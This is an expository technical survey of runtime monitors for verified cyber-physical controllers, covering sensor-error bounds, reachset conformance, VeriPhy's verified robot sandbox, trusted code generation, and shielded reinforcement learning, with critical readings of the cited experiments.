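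### Slow drift and the value of a history

Mitsch and Platzer's main example is a pair of aircraft. The first flies straight at a constant speed. The second can fly straight or turn in a circle to avoid the first, whose speed it measures with an error of up to 0.1. The second aircraft may choose a manoeuvre only if it is safe for every speed within 0.1 of the reading. Because the first aircraft's speed is constant in the model, two successive readings can differ by at most 0.2, and the monitor raises an alarm if they differ by more.

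In Mitsch and Platzer's illustration, the speed starts at 0.5 and then drifts. The monitor accepts the readings at times 6 and 7 because each is close enough to the one before. It raises an alarm at time 8, when the reading changes by more than 0.2 in a single step. If every change had stayed within 0.2, it would never have raised an alarm. They show that over n accepted steps the true value can move up to 2u(n + 1) from the value the model predicts. With u = 0.1, that is 2.2 after ten steps, more than four times the original speed.

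Their remedy is to keep the range of values that all the readings so far allow. If readings can be off by up to 0.1, a first reading of 0.45 puts the speed between 0.35 and 0.55. A second reading of 0.58 puts it between 0.48 and 0.68, so only speeds from 0.48 to 0.55 fit both. A third reading of 0.67 means the speed is at least 0.57, so no constant speed fits all three. The monitor raises an alarm, although 0.67 is only 0.09 above the previous reading.

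The computer needs to store only the two ends of the range. For a quantity that changes, such as the tank's level, it first shifts the range by the change the model predicts. Random sensor noise helps narrow the range because readings err in different directions, and a narrower range lets the controller keep a smaller safety margin.

Much of this benefit disappears when the valve is imprecise, because older readings then add little to a new one. With δ = 0.05 and a 2-second cycle, the predicted range widens by 0.2 litres every cycle, while a single new reading with u = 0.05 gives a range only 0.1 litres wide.

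Mitsch and Platzer measured missed departures and false alarms in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors for the tank, the train and the aircraft classified every step correctly. With imprecise sensors, about 6% of the steps that the tank's monitor accepted were real departures, and it raised false alarms on about 7% of normal steps. The train and aircraft monitors missed no departures, but they raised false alarms on 2% and 19% of normal steps, respectively. The aircraft figure comes from only five runs of 15 cycles each. The tank's misses are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that J holds but not that the monitor detects every disturbance.

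### Checking only what the proof uses

A safety proof often needs much less than the exact path. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, take advantage of this for a small robot that drives towards an obstacle. Let d now stand for the distance to the obstacle and v for the robot's speed. The robot may drive at any speed up to its maximum V if d ≥ εV, and otherwise it must stop. An exact check would require d⁺ = d − vt⁺. The proof uses only the fact that, throughout the cycle,

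d ≥ v(ε − t)

This means that the gap is always at least as long as the distance the robot can still cover before its next decision. The inequality is true at the start of a cycle because d ≥ εV. It stays true because both sides shrink at the same rate, v. The monitor therefore checks that 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε and

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)

The robot's top speed is 25 centimetres per second and its longest cycle is 0.22 seconds, so it may drive only with at least 5.5 centimetres of clear space. Suppose the obstacle is 50 centimetres away, the robot drives at top speed, and 0.2 seconds later the sensor reads 10 centimetres because something has moved into the way. The exact check requires a reading of 45 centimetres, so it raises an alarm. The relaxed check requires only enough space for the 0.02 seconds that may remain in the cycle, which is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 centimetres, so it accepts the reading.

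The proof still holds after this jump because it does not use the old distance. It only requires the distance at the start of the next cycle to be non-negative, and 10 centimetres satisfies that. The controller then decides again using the new reading. It may keep driving at 10 centimetres but would have to stop at 3.

But the next cycle is safe only if the obstacle stays still, and the jump was evidence that it might not. Suppose an obstacle approaches at 50 centimetres per second while the robot drives towards it at 25. Readings taken every 0.2 seconds are 50, 35, 20 and 5 centimetres, and the relaxed check accepts all of them. At 5 centimetres the robot stops, and the obstacle hits it a tenth of a second later. The exact check would have raised an alarm at 35 centimetres, half a second before the collision.

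The same loss occurs with the tank. While the tank is filling or holding its level, the corresponding check is x⁺ + f⁺(ε − t⁺) ≤ m. The table compares three checks for a tank that starts at 0.3 litres with its valves ordered shut for 2 seconds. The middle check allows for a sensor error of 0.05.

| Next reading | Cause | Exact check | Check that allows for sensor error | Check of what the proof uses |
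|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | sensor noise | alarm | passes | passes |
| 0.38 | inlet lets in 0.04 litres per second | alarm | passes | passes |
| 0.15 | leak | alarm | alarm | passes |
| 0.70 | inlet stuck open | alarm | alarm | passes |

Ignoring the leak is an improvement, since a leak cannot make the tank overflow, but ignoring the stuck inlet loses the alarm at 0.7, which came before the overflow. A designer can run both checks, treating a failure of the proof-based check as a sign that the guarantee no longer holds and a failure of the other as an early warning.

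The relaxed check still requires a bound on sensor error. The robot's distance sensor can be off by 3 centimetres. If it reads 6 centimetres when the true distance is 3, the robot may drive and can hit the obstacle within the cycle. Bohrer and colleagues keep a safety margin of about 3 centimetres for such errors.

Some proofs also use equations, which noise can make false as easily as it can push a system off its exact path. For the two aircraft, Mitsch and Platzer built a monitor from the proof's invariants. It checks that a certain combination of position and heading stays exactly constant. They note that such monitors still assume perfect sensors and actuators, so the aircraft would also need the methods for hidden variables.

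### Choosing the bounds from recorded data

Engineers usually get values for u and δ by conformance testing. They record the machine's behavior, run the model from the same starting states with the same inputs, and adjust the bounds until the model covers what they recorded. The most common criterion is reachset conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) defines a model as reachset conformant if, at every time step of every possible test, the model's possible outputs include every output the real system can produce. This condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to transfer from the model to the machine.

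Enormous bounds would meet the criterion but make the model useless, so engineers look for the smallest bounds that meet it. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) does this for robots that touch objects, by optimising the model parameters and disturbance sets to make the reachable sets as small as possible while still enclosing every measurement. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) combines a similar search with the design of the controller. For the tank, if engineers record 1,000 cycles of 2 seconds with a very accurate sensor, and the largest gap between the predicted and measured levels is 0.06 litres, then the smallest bound that covers the recordings is δ = 0.03.

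Reachset conformance checks each moment separately, so a recording can pass even if no single run of the model goes through all its points. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) also defines simulation conformance, a step-by-step version in which the model must be able to reach each measured state from the one before it. A model monitor compares pairs of readings in the same way, so simulation conformance is the better test for choosing its bounds.

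*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* acknowledges that a finite set of samples can be used to check conformance only for those samples. If disturbances in different cycles are independent and conditions don't change, the next one has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the largest of 1,000 recorded disturbances. If that largest value is used as the bound for a robot that runs five cycles per second, a disturbance would exceed it every three or four minutes on average. Designers therefore need to add a margin to the largest value they have seen.

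The bounds can also be too small if the tool used to fit them and the tool used to verify the model compute reachable sets differently. As *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains, software can compute exact reachable sets only in special cases and otherwise computes somewhat larger ones. A measurement may then fall inside the enlarged set but outside the exact one. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* concludes that safety carries over only if verification uses the same algorithm as identification, or one that enlarges the sets even more. A proof in KeYmaera X covers only the model's exact behavior, so engineers who take bounds from a tool that enlarges the sets should test them again against the exact model.

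*Staying on Spec* (2026), a maritime case study, tested bounds of this kind after the fact. The researchers had measured disturbances in experiments and used them to compute reachable sets offline. They then compared the assumed range of disturbances with those in 60 trials with waves, and in two trials the disturbance fell outside that range. The paper notes that the system may still have stayed within its reachable sets, because the method for computing them emphasises the worst case.

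Two in 60 is still a high rate for an assumption that a safety argument depends on. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. The researchers also drew the control inputs the same way for the trials and the offline computation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the bounds hold when a controller behaves differently.

Larger bounds reduce false alarms, but they hide more departures and leave the controller less freedom. Suppose the tank's sensor has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 litres, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. For the check that compares successive readings:

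| Assumed error u (litres) | False alarms | Extra water per cycle that can pass (litres) | Largest flow at a reading of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 200 a day | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | about 18 a day | 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.06 | about 1 a day | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.08 | about 1 every 4 years | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The third column ignores the noise in the two readings, so the amount that goes undetected can be somewhat larger or smaller than listed. Even with u = 0.08, the sensor's error exceeds the bound about three times a day, almost always without an alarm. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the theorem's assumption about the sensor is only approximately true.

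### Which departures still escape

A departure within the bounds raises no alarm. The safety proof covers it, so it is not dangerous in itself, but it may be the beginning of a fault. For example, an inlet that lets in an extra 0.04 litres per second adds 0.08 litres per two-second cycle, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 litres. Logging the differences between readings and predictions would reveal this fault, because they would average 0.08 litres instead of about zero.

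Slow drift can escape a check that compares only two readings. Tracking the range of values that fit all the readings so far catches much of it, but sometimes too late, because the monitor detects the drift only when no value fits. If the tank's sensor is accurate at first and its error then grows slowly, the error can reach 0.1, twice the assumed bound, before that happens. Calibrating the sensor against a known level, such as an empty tank, reduces the problem.

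A monitor can also miss events between readings, though more frequent readings and the prediction monitor reduce the risk. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) describe safety software that can act between readings. This enforcer sits between a controller and the machine, and it can suppress, delay or insert commands. It uses a hybrid model to predict when the system will break a rule and intervenes at that moment.

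In one example, a car with a faulty cruise controller follows another car and must stay more than 10 metres behind it. The controller issues a command once per second. The enforcer's rules allow the car to accelerate only while the gap is at least 100 metres. At 5 seconds the gap is 101 metres and the car is still accelerating. The enforcer calculates that the gap will drop below 100 metres at 5.22 seconds, and at that moment it inserts a command to hold the speed, without waiting for the next tick. At 10.67 seconds it inserts a command to slow down. The enforcer's average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per event.

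This prevents harm that the model can predict between readings, but does not detect departures from the model. The example assumes the car in front keeps a constant speed of 50 kilometres per hour. If that car brakes just after a tick, the prediction is wrong, and the enforcer has no new measurement to correct it. As printed, the algorithm sets its state from the surroundings once, at the start, and calculates all later states from the model. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work.

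A monitor misses changes in variables that the model leaves out, unless they affect something it measures. Pouring a bucket of water into the tank, for example, raises the measured level. The robot's model, however, contains only the distance to an obstacle, the speed and the time. If the robot drives towards the top of a staircase, it detects no obstacle and every check passes until it falls. A stricter monitor for the same model would not help. The designer has to think of the hazard, add it to the model and fit a sensor that can detect it, such as one that points at the floor.

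False sensor readings are the hardest case, because every theorem here assumes that the sensor's error stays within its bound. A monitor cannot detect a level sensor that always reads 0.1 too low, even from a history of readings. Sensors can also miss obstacles. The robot's laser sensor detects about 94% of obstacles in a typical indoor setting. If it misses one 5 centimetres away and reports 200 centimetres of clear space, the relaxed check accepts the reading, because more space always satisfies it. The robot may then drive 5.5 centimetres and hit the obstacle. An exact check, or one with a modest tolerance, would have rejected the sudden jump from 5 to 200.

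Mitsch and Platzer suggest sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers before the readings reach the monitor. In the tank, a constant error in the float sensor would show up as a steady difference between its readings and those of a pressure gauge. A flow meter on each pipe would give a second estimate of how much the water should rise.

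## Does the guarantee survive in real code on a real robot?

A monitor formula is about real numbers, but a robot runs machine code, which can be wrong even when the formula is right. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in Copilot, a tool NASA uses to generate monitors as C programs. The sign function should return 0 for an input of 0, but the generated code returned 1.

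Errors can enter when a verified model is turned into running code. The model uses real numbers, which have unlimited size and precision, but a small processor may use 32-bit integers, which can overflow. The model also leaves choices open, such as "any flow up to the limit", while the program must pick one value. Finally, the compiler that translates the program into machine code can have bugs.

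Many tools leave this translation unproved. *A Component-Based Hybrid Systems Verification and Implementation Tool in KeYmaera X* (Müller, Mitsch and colleagues, 2019) describes a "systematic (but unverified)" method for turning models and monitors into C code. VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues published a year earlier, includes proofs of the translation down to the machine code.

### The sandbox

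VeriPhy's main example is the small robot with top speed V. Its speed v must be 0 unless its distance d from the obstacle is at least εV, the farthest it can travel in one cycle. An engineer first proves in KeYmaera X that d never becomes negative in this model. VeriPhy then generates a sandbox, a second hybrid program that wraps the advanced controller. In the sandbox below, x stands for all the variables together, A is the starting condition, and lines 2 to 7 repeat.

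| Line | Program | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x := ∗ ; ?(A) | read the sensors and settings, and start only if d, V and ε are not negative |
| 2 | x⁺ := extCtrl(x) | get a speed from the advanced controller |
| 3 | ?(ctrlMon) ∪ x⁺ := fallback(x) | keep that speed if the controller monitor accepts it, or stop |
| 4 | x := x⁺ | send the speed to the motors |
| 5 | x⁺ := ∗ | read the distance and the clock again |
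| 6 | ?(plantMon) | check the new readings against the model |
| 7 | x := x⁺ | store the readings for the next cycle |

ModelPlex derives the controller monitor in line 3. Apart from conditions on the signs of V and ε, it is

((d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0) ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ d⁺ = d

where ∨ means "or". The robot may drive if it has enough room, and it may always stop. The last two conditions make sure that the controller has restarted the stopwatch and has not altered the distance reading. Line 6 is the relaxed distance check, d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺), together with the cycle limit.

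Bohrer and colleagues prove that the sandbox is safe whatever speeds the advanced controller proposes. The proof needs three facts:

- The model allows every decision that passes line 3.
- If a decision passes line 3 and the next readings pass line 6, the invariant still holds.
- The fallback's own decision passes the controller monitor whenever the invariant holds.

A failed test in line 6 discards the run, so this theorem covers only a robot whose readings pass every time, not what happens after a reading fails.

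### Arithmetic that can answer "unknown"

Like ModelPlex, VeriPhy uses interval arithmetic. Its bounds are 32-bit integers. A comparison is true if it holds for all values in the intervals, false if it holds for none, and unknown otherwise. In the slides for their talk, Bohrer and colleagues take π to lie between 3 and 4 and e between 2 and 3. Then π < e is false, because π is at least 3 and e is at most 3. But π < e + 3 is true, and π < e + 1 is unknown because both sides lie between 3 and 4.

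They proved in Isabelle/HOL, a general-purpose theorem prover, that a verdict of true or false always agrees with the formula about real numbers. An unknown verdict doesn't settle whether the formula holds, so the program treats it as a failure. In line 3, the program then uses the fallback. The proof still covers this because the symbol ∪ allows the fallback at any time, even when the monitor would have accepted the controller's choice. In line 6, an unknown verdict counts as a departure.

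The intervals also protect against overflow. Suppose a faster robot has a top speed of 10 metres per second and a cycle limit of 220 milliseconds, and its program measures distance in nanometres. Then εV is 2.2 billion, just above the largest signed 32-bit integer. Ordinary machine arithmetic typically wraps such a number round to a negative one, so d ≥ εV would be true at any distance. VeriPhy detects the overflow and records the result as infinity, so the test fails and the robot stops.

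Bohrer and colleagues chose units that keep the real robot's values far from this limit. They measure time in milliseconds, speed in millimetres per second and distance in micrometres, so speed times time gives a distance without conversion. The starting distance of 75 centimetres is 750,000 micrometres, which fits in 20 bits, and εV is 250 × 220 = 55,000 micrometres. Sums and products of whole numbers are whole numbers, so calculations on exact readings need no rounding in these units, and only an overflow could make a verdict unknown.

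### Three provers and a compiler

KeYmaera X can reason about hybrid programs but not about 32-bit integers, so the safety proof has to move to a prover that can handle both. KeYmaera X writes out the proof step by step, and a separate checker checks each step. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the checker accepts only proofs of true formulas, if the arithmetic facts in the proof are true. The checker also guards against bugs in KeYmaera X, because a faulty proof would have to be accepted by both programs.

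The sandbox proofs run to about 200,000 steps. Checking one in Isabelle/HOL would have taken days, so the checker was turned into a stand-alone program, which checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

The sandbox becomes a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has been proved, in a third prover called HOL4, to produce machine code that behaves like the source program. The CakeML program is a loop that follows the table. It uses the advanced controller's speed whenever the controller monitor returns true, and the fallback otherwise. Where the hybrid program has x⁺ := ∗ for a sensor reading, the loop calls a C driver.

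The program also clears unused memory at the end of every cycle. Languages like CakeML normally do this whenever memory fills up, and the resulting pause could make a cycle last longer than ε.

### What the chain guarantees

The final theorem is about the machine code. Suppose that:

- the model has a safety proof, and the starting condition holds;
- the sensor, motor and other external functions behave as specified;
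- the program doesn't run out of memory;
- every reading passes the model monitor until somebody stops the loop.

Then the robot's physical state satisfies the safety condition, d ≥ 0. The advanced controller can propose any speed at all.

This theorem depends on some software that has not been proved correct. Bohrer and colleagues list a small handwritten parser and the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines that many other projects have tested. They also translated the checker's definitions from one prover to the other by hand, and they rely on an arithmetic solver whose answers the checker does not verify.

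The advanced controller must not overwrite the sandbox's memory. It must also return an answer, because the loop waits for one at line 2. If the controller hangs while the robot is moving, the motors keep their last speed, unless the engineer who connects the controller adds a timeout.

The drivers matter most for a real robot. Their specification is about 150 lines of HOL4 and requires the distance sensor's function to return the true distance. The user has to write C code that meets this specification. If that code returned nanometres instead of micrometres, every obstacle would seem a thousand times farther away, and both monitors would accept the readings until the robot was almost touching one.

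Even a correct driver can't return the true distance if the sensor is imprecise. The CakeML program stores each reading as an interval of zero width, which treats the sensor as exact. Wider intervals could represent the error, as Bohrer and colleagues point out, but they wouldn't work with the current monitor. If d were known only to lie between 47 and 53 centimetres, the condition d⁺ = d would evaluate to unknown, and the robot would never be allowed to drive. The sensor in the experiment can be off by 3 centimetres, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover that robot.

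### The robot and the obstacle

The robot was a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive machine built around a Raspberry Pi computer. A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor had only a slow Python driver. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it, at set speeds from 10 centimetres per second to its maximum of 25.

Bohrer and colleagues tried two advanced controllers. One kept to the set speed while that was safe and then stopped, and the monitor never overrode it. The other was faulty and jumped to full speed near the obstacle, and the sandbox replaced its decision with the fallback. They also tested a moving obstacle. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it.

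The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The model requires the robot to stop when it is closer than εV = 5.5 centimetres, the farthest it can travel between two decisions. The first reading below that threshold could therefore be anything from 5.5 down to 0, so 4.6 is fairly early.

The model also assumes that the robot stops instantly, while the real one needs about 2.5 centimetres to stop from full speed. Bohrer and colleagues allow for this in the sensed distance, in addition to their 3-centimetre safety margin. The margin was needed because, if the 2.6 centimetres is the robot's own reading, an error of 3 centimetres could hide a collision.

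The paper plots four runs on the real robot and gives no failure rate, so the experiment shows that the generated code is fast and precise enough for this hardware, but not how reliable it is. A simulation also shows that the sandbox isn't overly cautious. The faulty controller switched to full speed about 50 centimetres from the obstacle, and the sandbox let it continue for nearly two seconds, until the gap was about to become too short.

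### When the model monitor fails

The simulations also included departures from the model. Small sensor disturbances passed the model monitor's check, and the robot stayed safe. Large disturbances and a hostile obstacle failed the check, and the fallback took over.

It is unclear how well this worked. Bohrer and colleagues write that the fallback "ensured safety in simulation", but the plot's caption describes the runs with plant violations as collisions caused by the environment. For the hostile obstacle, both statements could be true if the robot had already stopped and the obstacle then ran into it. But such a collision would still violate the model's safety condition, d ≥ 0, which makes no exception for a stopped robot.

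If the advanced controller makes a bad decision, the sandbox uses the verified fallback instead and the loop continues. If the readings fail the model monitor, the verified loop ends, and the program calls a function that reports the violation and hands control to code the user has written. That code may try to stop the robot, but it is unverified. The verified program does not send a stop command before handing over control, so the motors keep the speed they received at line 4 until the user's code acts. Even a proof of that code could not guarantee much, because recovery after a departure from the model depends on assumptions that may just have failed.

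### A faster vehicle in a simulator

The GoPiGo3 model covers only straight-line motion at speeds the controller can set directly. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) applies VeriPhy to a vehicle that steers, accelerates and brakes. A planner supplies a series of waypoints, each with a line or arc leading to it and a permitted range of speeds. The vehicle has to stay within a strip around that path and reach the waypoint at a permitted speed. The planner is responsible for choosing paths that avoid obstacles, and the proof doesn't check that they do.

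If the vehicle is above the speed limit w for the next waypoint, the controller monitor checks that it still has room to slow down. On a straight path, an acceleration a passes if

vε + aε²/2 + ((v + aε)² − w²)/(2B) + r ≤ distance to the waypoint

where B is the braking rate and r is the tolerance. This is the switching condition for a Simplex car with w² subtracted, because the vehicle has to slow to w and not to a standstill. At 15 metres per second, with a limit of 10, braking of 5 metres per second squared, a cycle of 0.1 seconds and a tolerance of 1 metre, a vehicle that holds its speed for another cycle needs 1.5 + 12.5 + 1 = 15 metres. Curves need more room, because the inner edge of the strip is shorter than the outer one.

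Bohrer and colleagues also proved that the vehicle can reach its waypoint, as long as it is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead. This rules out a model so strict that the vehicle can stay safe only by standing still. The proof took 589 manual steps, compared with 279 for the safety proof.

They tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator with more detailed physics than the model, using a tolerance of 1 metre. A smooth controller steered in proportion to its error, at three speed settings, and a cruder one switched between hard left and hard right. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table shows how often the model monitor failed:

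| Track | Smooth controller | Hard left/right | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, medium speed | 8–14% | 37% | 41% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 4–11% | 19% | 21% |
| Wide curves, about 29 m/s | 66% | did not finish | 48% |

The controller monitor failed much less often, at most 4.7% of the time. There were no safety violations, and only the cruder controller failed to finish a track.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. That is right for the smooth controller on the two slower tracks. On the fast track, two-thirds of its readings failed the model monitor, so the proof does little to explain the absence of violations there. A wider strip would reduce the failures, but the planner would then have to keep a wider path clear. The proof also assumes perfect sensing, and AirSim did not simulate sensor errors. Bohrer and colleagues left tests on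 real hardware to future work.

Current versions of KeYmaera X lack several commands that the 2019 proofs used, so Ishii had to prove the model again from scratch when he adapted it for his tests of Autoware. He wrote his monitor by hand as a Python script that checks recorded drives, so no chain like VeriPhy's connects the script to the model. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, a summary of the VeriPhy project, mentions later work based on constructive hybrid games that aims to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of model.

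### Other ways to generate trusted code

VeriPhy leaves the controller unverified and proves the code around it. In *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024) instead generate the whole controller from a verified model of several processes that run in parallel and exchange messages. The code can't follow a differential equation exactly, so it calculates the motion in small time steps. They prove that, for any sufficiently small tolerance, some step size keeps the C program within that tolerance of the model up to a fixed time.

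The proof requires the model's quantities to stay away from the thresholds where decisions change. If a tank's controller opens the outlet at a level of 0.8, a program that calculates the level as 0.799 will leave it shut, and the program and the model will behave differently from then on. Wang and colleagues point out that VeriPhy preserves the model's safety but not its full behaviour. That result is weaker, but it lets VeriPhy accept any controller. Wang and colleagues tried their own method on a model of automatic cruise control.

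*From Timed Automata to Go* (2025) presents a tool for timed automata, which are models whose only continuous quantities are clocks. The tool takes models verified in the program UPPAAL, translates them into Go code, and adds monitors for their timing limits. In a case study of an industrial control system, the monitors detected and mitigated timing violations caused by older, unverified components. Such monitors can help check timing assumptions like the cycle limit ε, but they can't detect from timing alone that an obstacle has moved or a brake has failed.

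For Copilot, Scott and colleagues built a tool that checks each program the code generator produces, rather than proving the generator itself correct. The tool tries to prove that the C monitor and its specification raise the same alarms on the same inputs. It took just under a year to build, and it exposed the sign error and several other bugs, which the developers have fixed. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center used it on monitors that flew on drones to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal.

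Bohrer and colleagues had rejected this approach because it can be brittle, and Scott and colleagues ran into that problem. If a specification divides 150 by 255, the C compiler may do the division during compilation, and the tool can no longer match the two programs. The tool also assumes that the C compiler, Clang, is correct. It checks code compiled without optimisation, although users may turn optimisation on for the version they fly.

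By default, the tool checks that both programs perform the same floating-point operations in the same order, without computing the results. If rounding makes the specification give a wrong answer, the C program will give the same wrong answer. VeriPhy's intervals rule out that kind of error, but its proofs cover only 32-bit integer arithmetic, and Bohrer and colleagues list floating-point numbers as future work.

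## What should a learning agent do when its environment leaves the model?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Early in training it tries dangerous actions because it has not yet learned to avoid them. A shield prevents this by letting the agent take only actions proved safe under a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a program calculates the risk of every action in every state once before training, and the agent then receives a list of allowed actions at each step.

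According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the main weakness of existing shields is that designers build them from a fixed description of the environment and assume it is correct. If the description is wrong, the shield may permit a harmful action or forbid the only one that would help.

### Lifting the restriction

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, let the agent leave the shield when the model fails. They call the method justified speculative control, and it uses both of the monitors that ModelPlex derives. Each cycle has four steps:

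1. The model monitor compares the previous state, the last action and the current state.
2. If the model can explain the change, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts.
3. If the model cannot explain it, the agent may choose any action at all.
4. The system carries out the action, and the agent learns from the result.

The reason for step 3 is that the restriction came from a proof about the model, and the monitor has just shown that the model does not describe the environment. An action that is dangerous in the model may now be harmless, or even necessary.

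The safety theorem assumes that the model has a safety proof, that the starting condition holds and that the environment is accurately modelled. An accurate model is one where, whenever its controller could take an action, its plant can reach the state that follows. The agent must also be able to observe the whole state exactly. Under these conditions, every state the agent visits while learning is safe, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The proof uses the same induction over control cycles as ModelPlex's theorem.

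In an accurately modelled environment, step 3 should never happen, so the theorem doesn't cover how safe the agent is once it starts to speculate. The theorem also assumes a model monitor that raises no false alarms, which ModelPlex's correctness theorem doesn't guarantee. A false alarm makes a machine with a fixed fallback overcautious, but in justified speculative control it switches the shield off.

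### The cruise control experiments

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. Let g be the gap and w the rate at which it grows, so w is negative when the cars are getting closer. The follower may always open the gap, with relative acceleration A. It may close the gap, with relative acceleration B, only if

g + wT − BT²/2 ≥ (w − BT)²/(2A)

The left side is the gap after a full cycle of T seconds, and the right side is the distance then needed to cancel the closing speed. Suppose A is 4 metres per second squared, B is 2, T is 1 second and the cars are closing at 4 metres per second. At a gap of 20 metres, 15 metres would remain after the cycle and the car would need 4.5 to cancel the closing speed, so it may close in further. At a gap of 9 metres, only 4 would remain, so it has to open the gap.

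The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated total future reward for each action in each state. After training, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states where a crash was avoidable, and counted how many runs ended in a crash, how many lost the car in front, and how many followed it steadily.

| Training steps | Crashed, shielded | Fell behind, shielded | Steady, shielded | Crashed, unshielded | Fell behind, unshielded | Steady, unshielded |
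|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The theorem predicts this absence of crashes. Fulton and Platzer also write that the shielded agent fell behind less often and learned more efficiently, but their own figures contradict the first claim. The shielded agent lost the car in front from 96% of the starting states. Among the runs that didn't crash, 3.7% were steady after 100,000 steps with the shield and 3.1% without it. The experiment shows that the shield prevents crashes, but gives little reason to think that the agent learned to drive better.

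A second experiment deliberately violated the model by giving the gap a 5% chance at each step of suddenly shrinking by 2 units. After 100,000 training steps, the shielded policy crashed from 5 starting states and the unshielded one from 10,561.

Fulton and Platzer also tried a variant that steers a speculating agent back to states the model covers, which the basic algorithm does not do. The variant turns the monitor's yes-or-no conditions into a measure of how far the observed behaviour is from the model, and rewards the agent for reducing that distance while it speculates. With jumps in 5%, 25% and 50% of steps, the basic method crashed from 3, 18 and 41 starting states, and the variant from 2, 16 and 34. These differences are small enough that they could easily be due to chance.

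A sudden jump is also an easy kind of departure, because it is over after one step. The cars then move as the model predicts, so the monitor passes and the restriction returns. The low crash counts therefore mostly reflect the shield's effect between jumps. The restriction can even return without the guarantee, because a jump may leave the gap too short for any action to prevent a collision while the motion from there still fits the model.

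### Free choice or a fixed fallback

A Simplex design would respond to the same alarm by opening the gap as fast as possible. For some departures from the model, a fixed response like this is the worst one available. Suppose a repair swaps the signals to the water tank's inlet and outlet. The tank holds 1 litre and contains 0.5, and the controller runs every 0.1 seconds. The fallback commands the tank to drain at 1 litre per second, but the level rises by 0.1 litres per cycle, and the tank is full after five cycles. An agent free to try something else could command the tank to fill and find that the level drops.

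But the agent would have to discover this within five cycles, and nothing in its earlier experience suggests it. For a more ordinary departure, such as an extra inflow, draining still works, and letting the agent choose freely can only do worse. The natural objection to justified speculative control is that it removes the protection in unfamiliar conditions, where the agent's own judgement is least reliable. Neural Simplex avoids this problem by keeping its fallback in control while the network practises in simulation.

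The 2018 experiments can't settle the matter, because they compare the method only with unshielded learning and with its own variant. They don't test an agent that keeps obeying the controller monitor after an alarm, or one that hands control to a fallback. A later experiment by Fulton and Platzer, described below, supports the objection. The departure from the model lasted for a whole episode, and justified speculative control crashed 204 times in 1,000 episodes.

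The method makes most sense in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and the agent needs experience of states outside the model. Fulton and Platzer suggest combining it with other techniques for safe learning once the monitor has failed. On a physical machine, a designer could put a fallback in step 3 and allow speculation only in the simulator.

### Keeping several models

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) describes model update learning, which starts with several candidate models instead of one. Each candidate has its own safety proof and its own pair of monitors. In every cycle, the algorithm discards any candidate whose model monitor rejects the latest change of state. The agent then chooses among the actions that are safe under all the remaining candidates.

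The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road but only at 4 on a slippery one. Each road has its own candidate model. As before, the figures leave out the extra distance needed to allow for the length of a cycle.

| | Dry model | Slippery model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap needed at 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| Speed after 0.1 s of full braking | 19.2 m/s | 19.6 m/s |
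| Gap needed at that speed | 23.0 m | 48.0 m |

As long as both models remain possible, the car has to follow the stricter one and keep 50 metres clear. To find out which model is wrong, it can brake fully for a tenth of a second while the obstacle is still 80 metres away. If its speed drops to 19.2 metres per second, that rules out the slippery model, and the car may approach to within about 25 metres. If its speed drops only to 19.6, that rules out the dry model, and the car has to continue to keep 50 metres clear.

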